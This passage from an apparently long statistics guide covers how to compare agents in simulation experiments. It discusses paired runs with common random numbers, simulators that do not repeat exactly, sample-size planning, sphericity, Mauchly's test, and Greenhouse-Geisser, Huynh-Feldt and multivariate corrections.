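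The correlations between the two governments' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The table gives the estimated effects of the basic income under the mixed objective, with 95% confidence intervals. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Paired interval | Interval treating runs as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
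| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| GDP per head (100,000s) | −0.942 | −3.142 to 1.257 | −23.051 to 21.165 |
| Tax as a share of GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

The paired interval for GDP is a tenth as wide as the independent one. Narrowing the independent interval that much would take about 100 times as many runs. The paired analysis shows that the basic income reduced wealth inequality, while the independent interval also includes increases. For income inequality, the paired interval barely excludes zero.

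Sharma calculated the uncertainty of one experiment in two ways, so both columns of intervals come from the same runs and the estimated effects are identical. The independent intervals fairly estimate how wide the intervals from an unpaired experiment would be, because the variance formula needs only the two variances, which paired runs supply as well as unpaired runs do. But a real unpaired experiment would also have produced different point estimates. The 2012 pilot ran both designs, so it is the more direct test in this respect.

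Sharma suggests that two governments trained separately from the same seed end up with such similar results because training settles into one of a few tax regimes, and the seed largely determines which one. On this account, adding a basic income only adjusts policy within the regime. In support, the typical distance in GDP between the two governments trained from one seed was 6% to 15% of the variation between seeds. For wealth inequality, it was 50% to 70%, and the correlation was the lowest of any outcome, at 0.68. The gain from pairing therefore has to be worked out separately for each outcome. These results come from one simulator and one policy change, so correlations this high shouldn't be assumed elsewhere.

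### Negative correlation

Two conditions can be negatively correlated if what makes a map easy for one makes it hard for the other. For example, one planner might keep to the left side of the field and another to the right. If every map has exactly 100 disks, a map that is crowded on the left tends to be sparse on the right, so the two planners' path lengths move in opposite directions. Subtracting one path length from the other then adds the map differences together instead of cancelling them.

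When the correlation is negative, the paired analysis is still valid but less efficient, as Sharma points out. A paired t-test works directly from the differences, so its interval is correctly wider. A mixed model with a random baseline for each environment is less safe. The variance of the baselines can't be negative, so the model can't represent a negative correlation. It will usually estimate a correlation of zero and give too small a standard error.

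### Misaligned and diverging runs

Agents that use random draws at different rates lose the benefit of a shared seed. The correlation between their results usually falls towards zero, but Buffalo and colleagues warn that it can turn negative, in which case reusing the seed increases the variance of the estimated difference. Giving each type of event its own generator reduces the problem, although draws can still become misaligned within a type.

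Their placebo example also works as a test for misaligned random draws. The experimenter adds a step that makes random draws but has no effect on the simulated world, then runs the same seeds with and without it. If any outcome changes, the draws are misaligned, but even if none changes, they may still be misaligned somewhere this step didn't affect.

Tying each draw to an event fixes the problem but requires deciding which events count as the same. Buffalo and colleagues describe a patient who sees one health worker in the first scenario and another in the second. If the chance of infection belongs to the appointment, both scenarios use the same draw; if it belongs to the particular pair of people, they use different draws. A simulated office with unreliable tools requires a similar choice. The third tool call of the day could fail for every agent, or the refund tool could fail the first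 time anyone uses it. If the agents call their tools in different orders, these rules expose them to different failures.

Even perfectly aligned runs diverge once the two agents act differently, because the agents are then in different situations and later random draws apply to events that only one of them meets. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly the benefit of pairing fades in disease models that simulate every person individually. It compared two ways of reusing a seed: drawing all random numbers from one central generator, or matching each draw to the same decision, person and time step.

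One experiment used 500 seeds to compare continuing a male circumcision programme against HIV with stopping it. For infections averted within 5 years, the aligned version needed 24 times fewer simulations to reach the same standard error. This factor fell to 2.3 within 20 years and 1.4 within 50 years, because by then the programme had affected almost everyone in the simulation. The runs used for comparison already shared a seed, so these ratios measure the benefit of alignment, not of pairing as such.

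Klein and colleagues conclude that careful alignment also helps less when the intervention has a large effect. In a model of deaths from bleeding after childbirth, alignment gave a 38-fold saving when 10% of women received a preventive treatment, but only a threefold saving when 90% did. This limitation matters little, because large effects are easy to detect anyway. Two slightly different versions of one agent are likely to gain more from pairing than two agents with nothing in common.

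Paired runs stay more strongly correlated when they are short. *DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026) uses this to adjust the sensor inputs of simulated robot teams. The method proposes small random changes, compares the candidates in short runs with common random numbers, and keeps a change only if it raises the team's score by enough. Experiments that removed one component at a time indicated that the common random numbers were important for its gains in a mapping task. In a final comparison, however, shortening the runs may change what is being measured, because an agent that does well in the first minute may not go on to finish the task.

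### Simulators that do not repeat exactly

In many driving and robotics simulators, the same seed and agent can produce different runs, contrary to what we have assumed so far. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (several processes running at once) among the causes. When processes compete for a processor, the seed doesn't control the order in which they finish, so that order can vary from run to run.

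Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured the effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a video-game engine. They set up six scenes at a road junction, repeated each one 1,000 times with fixed routes, and recorded every position. With pedestrians alone, the runs were practically identical. With two cars, the standard deviation of a car's position peaked at 3 cm when they didn't collide, 31 cm when they did, and 59 cm when a car hit a pedestrian. In that last scene, the position of a second car not involved in the collision also began to vary between runs about five seconds later.

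Repeated runs deviated more when the computer was heavily loaded. Chance and colleagues kept the deviation below 1 cm by discarding everything after a collision and keeping processor use at or below 75%. A few repeats would not have revealed the problem, because in an early trial 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm.

Small deviations can change whether a test passes. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests flaky and discarded them. More recently, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin studied CARLA and another open-source simulator, MetaDrive, and found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios were flaky because runs did not repeat exactly. The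 problem persists, although the two rates aren't directly comparable because they depend on the simulator, the scenarios and what counts as a failure.

Paired conditions can't share this noise, so it limits the correlation between their scores. If repeating a run changes the score with variance τ², and the total variance across environments is σ², then the correlation ρ can't exceed 1 − τ²/σ². When a quarter of the variance comes from imperfect repetition, the correlation is at most 0.75 and a paired run is worth at most four independent ones. The random obstacle positions in the 2012 study limit the correlation in the same way.

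How much this matters depends on the outcome being measured. A car that ends up 59 cm to one side after driving 70 m has covered almost the same distance, so a comparison of path lengths would barely change. Collision rates, however, might become much less correlated between paired runs. Bias is also possible if one agent needs far more computing power than another and runs on the same machine as the simulator. The simulation could then be less stable for that agent, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the effect to the agent itself. Running the agents on separate hardware, or making the simulator wait for each decision, reduces this risk.

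### Choosing the number of environments

In medicine, researchers often have to plan a study from other people's published results. Lim (2025), in *Estimating sample size in dental research*, notes that this is difficult for repeated-measures ANOVA without earlier data, and had to assume hypothetical correlations to work through an example. Someone with a simulator can simply run a pilot:

1. Choose one main outcome and the smallest difference δ that would matter in practice.
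2. Run one condition twice in each of about 20 environments. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates the ceiling on ρ. If it is lower than expected, look for misaligned draws or an unstable simulator before going on.
3. Run the other conditions in the same environments.
4. For each pair of conditions, subtract the scores environment by environment and calculate the standard deviation s of the differences.
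5. Calculate n = 7.85 × s²/δ² and add about two environments.

The number 7.85 is the square of 1.960 + 0.842, the standard normal values for a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. The two extra environments compensate for having to estimate s from the data. The formula agrees well with specialised software. Lim's paired example compares two kinds of photograph of 27 tooth sites, with a mean difference of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.64. The formula gives 38.2 plus two, which rounds up to 41 sites, the same as the free program G*Power. The comparison was significant (p = 0.029), but if the true difference were exactly the observed one, a test with 27 sites would detect it only 62% of the time.

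For the agents in the table at the start of this section, with δ = 5 and ρ = 0.4, the variance of the differences is 2 × 400 × 0.6 = 480. The formula gives 151 environments for the paired design, or 302 runs. An unpaired design would need 251 environments per agent, or 502 runs. With ρ = 0.8, the paired design would need only about 50 environments.

The procedure uses s rather than ρ because the variance of the differences already reflects the correlation and any inequality between the variances. A small pilot also estimates ρ imprecisely. If 20 environments give a correlation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.72. The estimate s² is also uncertain, and if it is too low, the experiment will be too small. Multiplying s² by 1.39 after a pilot with 20 environments gives a value that the true variance will exceed only about one time in five. In the example, this raises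 n from 151 to about 210.

The difference observed in the pilot is also noisy, so using it as δ could make the main experiment too small if the pilot overestimates the true difference. With three or more conditions, the safest choice is to plan for the pair with the largest s among the comparisons that matter. For the overall F test, a power program can calculate power from the noncentrality parameter.

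Spare computing time is better used on new environments than on repeated runs in the old ones. Let v be the variance across environments of the true difference between two agents, and τ² the variance of repeated runs. With r runs per agent in each of n environments, the variance of the estimated difference is (v + 2τ²/r)/n. For a fixed total number of runs, this is smallest when r = 1. Repeats make sense when environments take a lot of work to build, as with hand-made maps, or when the experimenter wants to know how much of the variation comes from the agents' own inconsistency.

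## What is sphericity, and what does Mauchly's test show?

Sphericity means that the differences between conditions all have the same variance, whichever pair of conditions we compare. To check it, we subtract one agent's score from another's on each map and measure how much the result varies from map to map. In the running table, the three sets of differences are:

| Map | B − A | C − A | C − B |
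|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Variance | 3.33 | 2.00 | 6.67 |

The three variances average 4.00, and half of that is 2.00, the residual mean square from the ANOVA. The residual mean square is always half the average variance, because each difference contains the residuals of two runs. Repeated-measures ANOVA therefore uses the same average estimate of noise for every difference. If the true variances were those in the table, that estimate would be too low for comparing B and C and too high for comparing A and C.

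Sphericity often fails when some pairs of conditions are more alike than others. Two versions of one planner tend to do poorly on the same maps, so the difference between them varies less from map to map than the difference between either version and an unrelated planner. The same problem arises when conditions have a natural order, such as the number of obstacles, because a field with 20 obstacles has more in common with one with 30 than with one with 60.

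*A comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Analysis Strategies for Repeated Measures Designs* (Rogan, 1978) separates two causes of unequal correlations. The first is the order of measurement, because people's results on neighbouring occasions tend to be similar. Randomising the order can even out these correlations. The second is the conditions themselves, and changing the order does not remove their effect. Restarting a simulator from a saved state eliminates the first cause but not the second.

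### Compound symmetry is sufficient but not necessary

Under compound symmetry (equal variances and equal covariances), every difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so sphericity holds. The reverse isn't true. Rogan gives this covariance matrix for three conditions, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
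| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The largest variance is five times the smallest, and the correlations range from 0.29 to 0.67. Yet the variances of the differences are 1 + 3 − 2(0.5), 1 + 5 − 2(1.5) and 3 + 5 − 2(2.5), which all equal 3.

Huynh and Feldt described the general pattern in 1970. Each condition i has its own constant ψᵢ, and all conditions share a constant τ²:

variance of condition i = 2ψᵢ + τ²

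covariance of conditions i and j = ψᵢ + ψⱼ

The variance of a difference is (2ψᵢ + τ²) + (2ψⱼ + τ²) − 2(ψᵢ + ψⱼ) = 2τ². The ψs cancel, so the variance is the same for every pair. In Rogan's matrix, τ² is 1.5 and the ψs are −0.25, 0.75 and 1.75. Compound symmetry is the special case in which all the ψs are equal.

The ψs can differ because the F test for conditions depends only on differences within environments. Adding the same number to every agent's score on a map leaves those differences unchanged, even if the number depends on how the agents did there, for example by being larger on maps where agent 3 did badly. This would change the variances and covariances of the scores but not the result of the F test. There is a limit to how unequal the ψs can be, because no weighted sum of the scores can have a negative variance. Nakayama's *Multiple Comparisons with the Best Using Common Random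 Numbers for Steady-State Simulations* gives the condition for k systems as τ² > √(kΣψ²) − Σψ. For Rogan's matrix the bound is 1.08, so a τ² of 1.5 is large enough.

Nakayama also tested what happens when a simulation study assumes sphericity. He simulated four queues with the same average arrival rate but different average service times, and calculated intervals for how far each queue was from the best one. One method assumed sphericity, while the other estimated a separate variance for each difference. He divided each long run into five consecutive stretches, which served as the environments. The intervals were meant to be correct 90% of the time. With common random numbers for both arrivals and service, and the longest runs, the sphericity-based intervals were correct in 82.6% of 2,000 repetitions and the others in 94.2%. Sphericity was unlikely here, because slower service makes a queue's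 length fluctuate more. Nakayama mentions earlier simulations in which such intervals performed well as long as all covariances were positive, so assuming sphericity doesn't always make intervals this unreliable.

Aksakallı and Ceyhan define sphericity as equal variances and equal correlations among the repeated measures. This is compound symmetry, a common simplification of sphericity. According to *Repeated-Measures Designs*, older textbooks usually state the requirement as compound symmetry, and sphericity without compound symmetry is possible but unlikely in practice.

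Aksakallı and Ceyhan accept a model with compound symmetry only if Mauchly's test is not significant. A significant result is evidence against compound symmetry, since compound symmetry implies sphericity, but a non-significant result can't establish it. Data with Rogan's covariance matrix would usually give a non-significant result however many environments there were, even though the conditions have variances of 1, 3 and 5. Comparisons between conditions would still be sound, but a model with one common variance would give the wrong uncertainty for each condition's own mean.

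### Two conditions and several factors

Sphericity always holds with two conditions because there is only one pairwise difference. It also holds for any effect with one degree of freedom in a larger design. Langenberg, Helm and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Testing, and Relaxing Sphericity of Repeated Measures ANOVA*, illustrate this with a study of children who read two types of sentence in each of three school grades. Comparing the sentence types involves one difference, so it needs no sphericity assumption. The effect of grade and the interaction have two degrees of freedom each, and each requires its own sphericity assumption.

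Langenberg and colleagues warn that the definition by pairwise differences is misleading in designs with more than one repeated factor, because a reader might conclude that the differences between all six combinations of sentence and grade must be equally variable. For the effect of grade, only the differences between the three grade averages, each taken over the two sentence types, need to be equally variable. Likewise, the test for obstacle number in the 2012 study concerns five averages per map, not all 95 combinations of window and number.

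### Mauchly's test step by step

John Mauchly published the test in 1940. Its null hypothesis is that sphericity holds. With k conditions and n environments, the calculation has four steps.

**1. Form k − 1 orthonormal contrasts.** A contrast is a weighted sum of the scores in one environment, with weights that add up to zero. It therefore measures differences between conditions and ignores how hard the environment is overall. Contrasts are orthonormal if the squared weights of each add up to 1 and, for any two of them, the products of matching weights add up to 0. For three agents, one such pair is (B − A)/√2 and (2C − A − B)/√6:

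| Map | (B − A)/√2 | (2C − A − B)/√6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 3.27 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 6.94 |
| 4 | 4.95 | 5.31 |

**2. We calculate their covariance matrix.** The two contrasts have variances of 1.667 and 2.333 and a covariance of −1.347. Under sphericity, the true variances would be equal and the true covariance zero. If we plotted each map as a point with the two contrasts as coordinates, the points would spread equally in every direction, which gives sphericity its name.

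The eigenvalues of the matrix are the variances along the longest and shortest axes of this cloud, here 3.39 and 0.61. Another set of orthonormal contrasts would only rotate the cloud, so the eigenvalues and the test result would stay the same.

**3. Calculate W.** Mauchly's statistic divides the determinant of the matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues, by their mean raised to the power k − 1:

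W = determinant / (mean eigenvalue)^(k − 1)

W is 1 when all the eigenvalues are equal and 0 when any of them is zero. The determinant is 1.667 × 2.333 − 1.347² = 2.074. The mean eigenvalue is 2.00, which is again the residual mean square, so W = 2.074/2.00² = 0.52.

**4. Convert W to a p-value.** With p = k − 1, the test statistic is

χ² = −[n − 1 − (2p² + p + 2)/(6p)] × ln W

If sphericity holds and the data are normal, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k(k − 1)/2 − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the number of constraints sphericity imposes. For three conditions, a covariance matrix has six separate entries and Huynh and Feldt's form has four constants, leaving two degrees of freedom. In the running table, the bracket equals 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. Multiplying it by −ln 0.52 gives a χ² of about 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.52.

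The chi-square distribution is exact with three conditions. With more than three, it is an approximation that works best with many environments. *The distribution of the sphericity test criterion* gives exact critical values, including those for small samples, for 4 to 10 variables, which correspond to designs with 5 to 11 conditions.

If environments fall into groups, such as clutter types, we calculate the covariance matrix within each group and pool the matrices. The total number of environments minus the number of groups then replaces n − 1. With or without groups, the test needs at least as many degrees of freedom for environments as there are contrasts, because otherwise the determinant is zero whatever the true variances are. A test on all 95 combinations in the 2012 study would check 4,464 constraints with only 100 maps for each clutter type.

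### Epsilon

Mauchly's test gives a p-value, but it doesn't measure how far the data are from sphericity. Epsilon (ε) does, using the same eigenvalues:

ε = (sum of eigenvalues)² / [(k − 1) × sum of squared eigenvalues]

ε is 1 when the eigenvalues are all equal and falls to its minimum, 1/(k − 1), when all but one are zero, meaning that the differences between conditions vary along only one dimension. With three conditions, ε ranges from 0.5 to 1, and the estimate for the running table is 4.00² / [2 × (3.39² + 0.61²)] = 0.675.

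W is a poor substitute for ε as a measure of how severe a sphericity violation is. W depends on the product of all the eigenvalues, so it can be close to zero when only one of many is small. Its usual size also depends on the number of conditions.

*Repeated measures ANOVA and adjusted F-tests when sphericity is violated* (2023) simulated normal data with three, four or six repeated measures and samples of 10 to 300. When ε was below about 0.70, the ordinary F test at the 5% level gave false positives more than 7.5% of the time, whatever the sample size. When ε was between 0.70 and 0.90, the rate was around 6% to 7%.

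An estimate of 0.675 would therefore be a reason for concern if it were reliable, even though Mauchly's test was far from significant. With only four maps, however, the estimate is almost as uninformative as the test. Even if sphericity held perfectly and the scores were normal, the estimate of ε from three conditions and four environments would average 0.69, because chance makes some sample variances larger than others, which pulls the estimate down. With ten environments, it would average 0.85. The estimate from the running table is about what we would expect from spherical data, but it is also compatible with a serious violation.

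### Few environments and many environments

For three conditions, the p-value of Mauchly's test simplifies to W raised to the power (n − 2)/2, and ε equals 1/(2 − W). We can therefore calculate how far the estimate of ε must fall before the test becomes significant at the 5% level:

| Environments | Largest significant W | Corresponding estimate of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.513 |
| 10 | 0.473 | 0.655 |
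| 20 | 0.717 | 0.779 |
| 50 | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.944 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| 10,000 | 0.9994 | 0.9994 |

With four environments, Mauchly's test is significant only if the estimate of ε is close to its worst possible value. With ten environments and a true ε of 0.70, the test still detects the violation only a little over 40% of the time, compared with over 80% with 20 environments. These figures are approximate and assume normal data.

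Real Statistics' *Additional information about sphericity* rejects Mauchly's test for its lack of power and recommends the more powerful John–Nagao–Sugiura test instead. Switching can help with four or more conditions but makes no difference with three. The John–Nagao–Sugiura test is based on the estimate of ε, which with three conditions depends only on Mauchly's W, so both tests rank all possible data sets in the same order from most to least spherical.

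The opposite problem arises with many environments. Suppose 1,000 maps give differences with variances of 93, 100 and 107. Mauchly's test is significant (p = 0.04), so a researcher who follows the usual rule would conclude that sphericity is violated. But the estimate of ε is 0.994, and if the true value is that high, the ordinary F test still has a false-positive rate of about 5%.

In large samples, Mauchly's test detects real departures from sphericity that are too small to matter. Lancaster University's *Mauchly test* repeats the common criticism that the test misses violations in small samples and finds them too often in large ones. But when the data are normal and sphericity holds exactly, the test gives about 5% false positives at any sample size. Langenberg and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 30 to 100 subjects. Since no two pairs of agents are likely to have exactly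 equal difference variances, almost any comparison of three or more agents will fail the test if it includes enough environments.

Experiments with people rarely have samples this large, because each additional participant takes time and money. With a simulator, an experimenter can run thousands of environments overnight, so whether Mauchly's test is significant may depend mostly on how many environments they run.

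### Skewed outcomes

Mauchly's test also reacts to data that aren't normal. Rogan simulated experiments with four conditions and 39 subjects in three equal groups. In one version the scores were normal, and in the other they had a long right tail. The table shows how often the test rejected sphericity at the 5% level when all groups had the same covariance matrix:

| True ε | Normal data | Skewed data |
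|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 19.8% |
| 0.96 | 17.1% | 33.8% |
| 0.75 | 96.0% | 94.9% |

Sphericity holds in the first row, so every rejection there is a false alarm, and skewed scores made false alarms about four times as common. Adding environments doesn't solve this, because occasional extreme values make a sample variance fluctuate more at any sample size, and the chi-square distribution accounts only for the fluctuation expected in normal data.

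Simulations often produce long-tailed outcomes, such as the minefield agent's occasional very long paths. A few such runs under one condition can inflate the variance of every difference involving that condition. Mauchly's test is much more sensitive to non-normality than the ordinary F test, whose sphericity assumption it checks.

Rogan also found that, with normal data, the test wrongly rejected sphericity 9.4% of the time when the groups had different covariance matrices but the pooled matrix was spherical. This could affect a study with several types of environment if the agents' results vary more in one type than in another.

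### Should the test decide the analysis?

Many researchers use Mauchly's test to decide which analysis to report. If it isn't significant, they report the ordinary F test, and if it is, they correct the F test or choose another method. Some textbooks recommend this. The argument for it, which Rogan attributes to Rouanet and Lépine, is that the ordinary F test is the most powerful valid test when sphericity holds, so giving it up without evidence of a violation would sacrifice power unnecessarily.

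Rouanet and Lépine themselves saw the difficulty with using a preliminary test to decide whether to trust the F test. Depending on the number of environments, the preliminary test may detect violations too small to matter or miss serious ones, so its result doesn't show whether the F test can be trusted. With few environments, researchers tend to trust the F test when they shouldn't, because they take a lack of evidence against sphericity as evidence for it.

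Rogan compared the gate with the simpler policy of always using the same alternative method. The gate combined Mauchly's test with a check that the groups had equal covariance matrices. Across 2,000 simulated data sets per setting, the two policies had almost identical false-positive rates and power. The preliminary test was so sensitive to violations and to non-normal data that it usually led to the alternative method anyway, and Rogan concluded that it was not useful for choosing an analysis. These simulations had 39 subjects and four conditions, so they don't show how the gate performs with only five or ten environments, where it would miss violations more often.

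*Repeated-Measures Designs* refers to the test's "extreme lack of robustness" and favours always applying a correction or using a method that doesn't assume sphericity. Real Statistics also advises correcting in all cases, which seems the better policy for simulation experiments too. The estimate of ε and the variances of the pairwise differences show how large the departure from sphericity is and which agents cause it, and the p-value adds little to them. These figures are precise enough to use directly with a thousand environments but not with four, where the only remedy is to run more.

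## What should be done when sphericity fails?

The most common remedy is to keep the F ratio and compare it with a stricter critical value. A multivariate test, or a mixed model with a less restrictive covariance structure, avoids the sphericity assumption. All three methods control false positives well with hundreds of environments, but with 15 or 20, some mixed models produce false positives in more than half of all experiments.

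### Why the ordinary F test rejects too often

The numerator of F is an average of k − 1 squared contrasts between the condition means. When sphericity holds, these contrasts are equally noisy, and chance fluctuations in one tend to offset those in another. When it fails, one or two noisy contrasts dominate the average, so it varies more from experiment to experiment. The critical value in the F table is too low for this extra variation, and F exceeds it too often.

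Box (1954), in *Some Theorems on Quadratic Forms*, worked out the size of the effect. If the conditions have equal means and the data are normal, the sum of squares for conditions behaves like

λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + … + λₖ₋₁zₖ₋₁²

where the zs are independent standard normal variables and the λs are the eigenvalues from the previous section, the variances along the axes of the cloud of contrasts. This sum has mean Σλ and variance 2Σλ². A chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom, multiplied by a constant c, has mean ch and variance 2c²h. The two match if

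h = (Σλ)² / Σλ² = (k − 1)ε

The same calculation for the residual gives (n − 1)(k − 1)ε. F therefore approximately follows an F distribution with both degrees of freedom multiplied by ε. In *An Extension of Box's Results on the Use of the F Distribution*, Geisser and Greenhouse extended the result to designs with several groups.

In the worst case, ε is 1/(k − 1) and F has only 1 and n − 1 degrees of freedom. With six conditions and ten environments, the usual critical value is 2.42, and an F with 1 and 9 degrees of freedom exceeds it about 15% of the time. The highest false positive rate in the simulations of *Repeated measures ANOVA and adjusted F-tests when sphericity is violated* was 15.86%. With six conditions, the worst-case rate never falls below about 14%, however many environments are added. Milder violations raise it much less, and Box found only small effects for moderate differences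 in variance.

### Three ways to choose epsilon

The correction leaves F unchanged and multiplies both degrees of freedom by ε. The true ε is unknown, so the experimenter has to estimate it or assume its lowest possible value.

The lower-bound correction sets ε to its minimum, 1/(k − 1), which gives 1 and n − 1 degrees of freedom whatever the covariances. *Repeated-Measures Designs* describes this test as "exceedingly conservative", because real data are rarely that far from spherical. But a result that is significant under this test needs no further correction. In the 2012 pilot, F for the number of obstacles was 45.91 on 100 shared maps. The critical value with 1 and 99 degrees of freedom is 3.94, so a failure of sphericity can't explain that result.

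**The Greenhouse-Geisser estimate.** This is the sample value ε̂, calculated from the eigenvalues of the contrasts as in the previous section. Greenhouse and Geisser, in *On Methods in the Analysis of Profile Data*, give an equivalent formula that uses the covariance matrix of the scores directly:

ε̂ = k²(v̄ − m̄)² / {(k − 1)[Σs² − 2kΣr̄² + k²m̄²]}

Here v̄ is the mean of the variances, m̄ is the mean of all entries in the matrix, Σs² is the sum of all squared entries, and Σr̄² is the sum of the squared row means.

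Greenhouse and Geisser's example compares the answers of 128 mothers, in five groups, on six scales of a questionnaire. The interaction between group and scale had an F of 6.63 with 20 and 615 degrees of freedom. The estimated ε of 0.82 reduced the degrees of freedom to about 16 and 503, and the lower bound would have reduced them to 4 and 123. The result was significant at the 0.1% level either way. At the time, nobody knew how using an estimated ε would affect the test, so Greenhouse and Geisser recommended the lower bound unless the sample was large.

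**The Huynh-Feldt estimate.** The Greenhouse-Geisser estimate tends to be too low when the true ε is near 1. Huynh and Feldt (1976), in *Estimation of the Box Correction for Degrees of Freedom from Sample Data*, replaced the numerator and denominator of ε̂ with unbiased estimates of the corresponding true quantities. The result is

ε̃ = [n(k − 1)ε̂ − 2] / {(k − 1)[n − 1 − (k − 1)ε̂]}

and any value above 1 counts as 1. The ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased, so Huynh and Feldt checked it by simulation, with 18,000 normal data sets per setting. The table shows their results for five conditions and ten subjects, with tests at the 5% level:

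| True ε | Average ε̂ | Average ε̃ | False positives, Greenhouse-Geisser | False positives, Huynh-Feldt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.418 | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.522 | 0.495 | 0.639 | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| 0.752 | 0.596 | 0.809 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.937 | 2.9% | 4.6% |

The Greenhouse-Geisser correction is too strict when sphericity holds or nearly holds, and the Huynh-Feldt correction is slightly too lenient when sphericity fails badly. The two corrections converge as the number of environments grows.

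If the N environments fall into g groups, the formula for ε̃ uses N − g in place of n − 1 and N − g + 1 in place of n. Huynh and Feldt printed N instead of N − g + 1, which makes the correction slightly too weak. With 600 maps in six groups, the difference is negligible.

### The running table

In the running table, F is 40.7 and ε̂ is 0.675. The Greenhouse-Geisser correction multiplies the 2 and 6 degrees of freedom by 0.675, which gives 1.35 and 4.05. The Huynh-Feldt formula gives (4 × 1.35 − 2) / [2 × (3 − 1.35)] = 1.03. This estimate is capped at 1, which leaves the degrees of freedom at 2 and 6.

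| Correction | Degrees of freedom | Critical F at 5% | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or Huynh-Feldt | 2 and 6 | 5.14 | 0.0003 |
| Greenhouse-Geisser | 1.35 and 4.05 | 7.28 | 0.0025 |
| Lower bound | 1 and 3 | 10.13 | 0.0078 |

The p-value is below 0.01 in every row, so the conclusion that the agents differ doesn't depend on sphericity. If F had been 6, the difference would have been significant under the first test but not under the other two.

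### The multivariate test

The multivariate test treats the scores from one environment as a single observation with k parts. Its null hypothesis is that the k − 1 differences between conditions all have a true mean of zero. It doesn't assume sphericity, because it estimates a separate variance for each difference and a separate covariance for each pair of differences.

For one group of environments, the test statistic is Hotelling's T². If d is the column of average differences and S is the covariance matrix of the differences, then

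T² = n × d′S⁻¹d

F = T² × (n − k + 1) / [(n − 1)(k − 1)]

With normal data, this F has exactly k − 1 and n − k + 1 degrees of freedom. Any k − 1 differences give the same F, as long as none can be calculated from the others. In the running table, B − A and C − A have means of 5 and 9, variances of 3.33 and 2.00, and a covariance of −0.67. T² is 244.3, so F is 81.4, with 2 and 2 degrees of freedom and p = 0.012.

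This F is twice as large as the ordinary one, but its p-value is also larger, because estimating the whole covariance matrix from four maps leaves only two degrees of freedom in the denominator. The test requires at least as many environments as conditions, and it has little power when there are only a few more. The test would have 94 and 6 degrees of freedom if applied to all 95 combinations in the 2012 study with the 100 maps of one clutter type.

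Huynh and Feldt compare power for five conditions when sphericity holds. With 10 subjects, the power was about 0.74 with the Greenhouse-Geisser correction and 0.81 with their own. Hotelling's test had a power of 0.57 with 11 subjects. They considered Hotelling's test a good alternative with more than 20 subjects, when its power is comparable and it controls false positives more precisely.

With many environments, the multivariate test can find differences that the corrected F test misses. Suppose A and B are two versions of one planner, and B's paths average 1 unit longer than A's, with the difference having a standard deviation of 2 across maps. An unrelated planner, C, has a mean path length halfway between theirs, and its differences from each of them have a standard deviation of 20. If 100 maps give exactly these figures, the ordinary F is 0.19, because its denominator averages the noise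 from all three pairs. The multivariate F is 12.4 (p < 0.0001), because it measures the difference between A and B against that difference's own small variance. Correcting the degrees of freedom can't recover this power, because it only makes the test stricter.

### Mixed models with a chosen covariance

A mixed model lets the experimenter choose the covariance structure. With compound symmetry, it normally reproduces the ordinary F test, including its excess false positives when sphericity fails. With an unstructured covariance matrix, it makes no assumption about the variances and covariances, like the multivariate test. Many structures lie between these two, and a suitable one can need far fewer parameters than the unstructured matrix. Unlike the multivariate test, mixed models can also use environments in which some runs are missing.

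The p-values are usually approximate, because the software estimates the covariance matrix and then calculates the uncertainty of the condition means largely as if that estimate were exact. This works when there are many environments but can fail badly when there are few. The Kenward-Roger correction adjusts the standard errors and degrees of freedom to compensate.

### Which methods kept the 5% level?

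Haverkamp and Beauducel (2017), in *Violation of the Sphericity Assumption and Its Effect on Type-I Error Rates*, compared five methods in SPSS: the ordinary F test, both corrections, and mixed models with compound symmetry and with an unstructured matrix. They generated normal data with no real differences between conditions, using 3, 6 or 9 conditions and 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 subjects, with sphericity met or violated. Across the five methods, this makes 150 design cells, with 5,000 samples in each. To violate sphericity, they gave the odd-numbered conditions correlations of 0.8 with one another and left the others uncorrelated. With nine conditions, this implies an ε of about 0.54. They found similar results with more strongly correlated data.

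The Huynh-Feldt correction kept the false-positive rate close to 5% throughout. The Greenhouse-Geisser correction was slightly too strict with 20 subjects and six or more conditions when sphericity held. When sphericity failed, the ordinary F test and the compound-symmetry model gave almost identical false-positive rates, which rose above 7.5% with nine conditions. The unstructured model did worst, giving about 23% false positives with nine conditions and 20 subjects, whether or not sphericity held. Its rate was still above 7.5% with 60 subjects.

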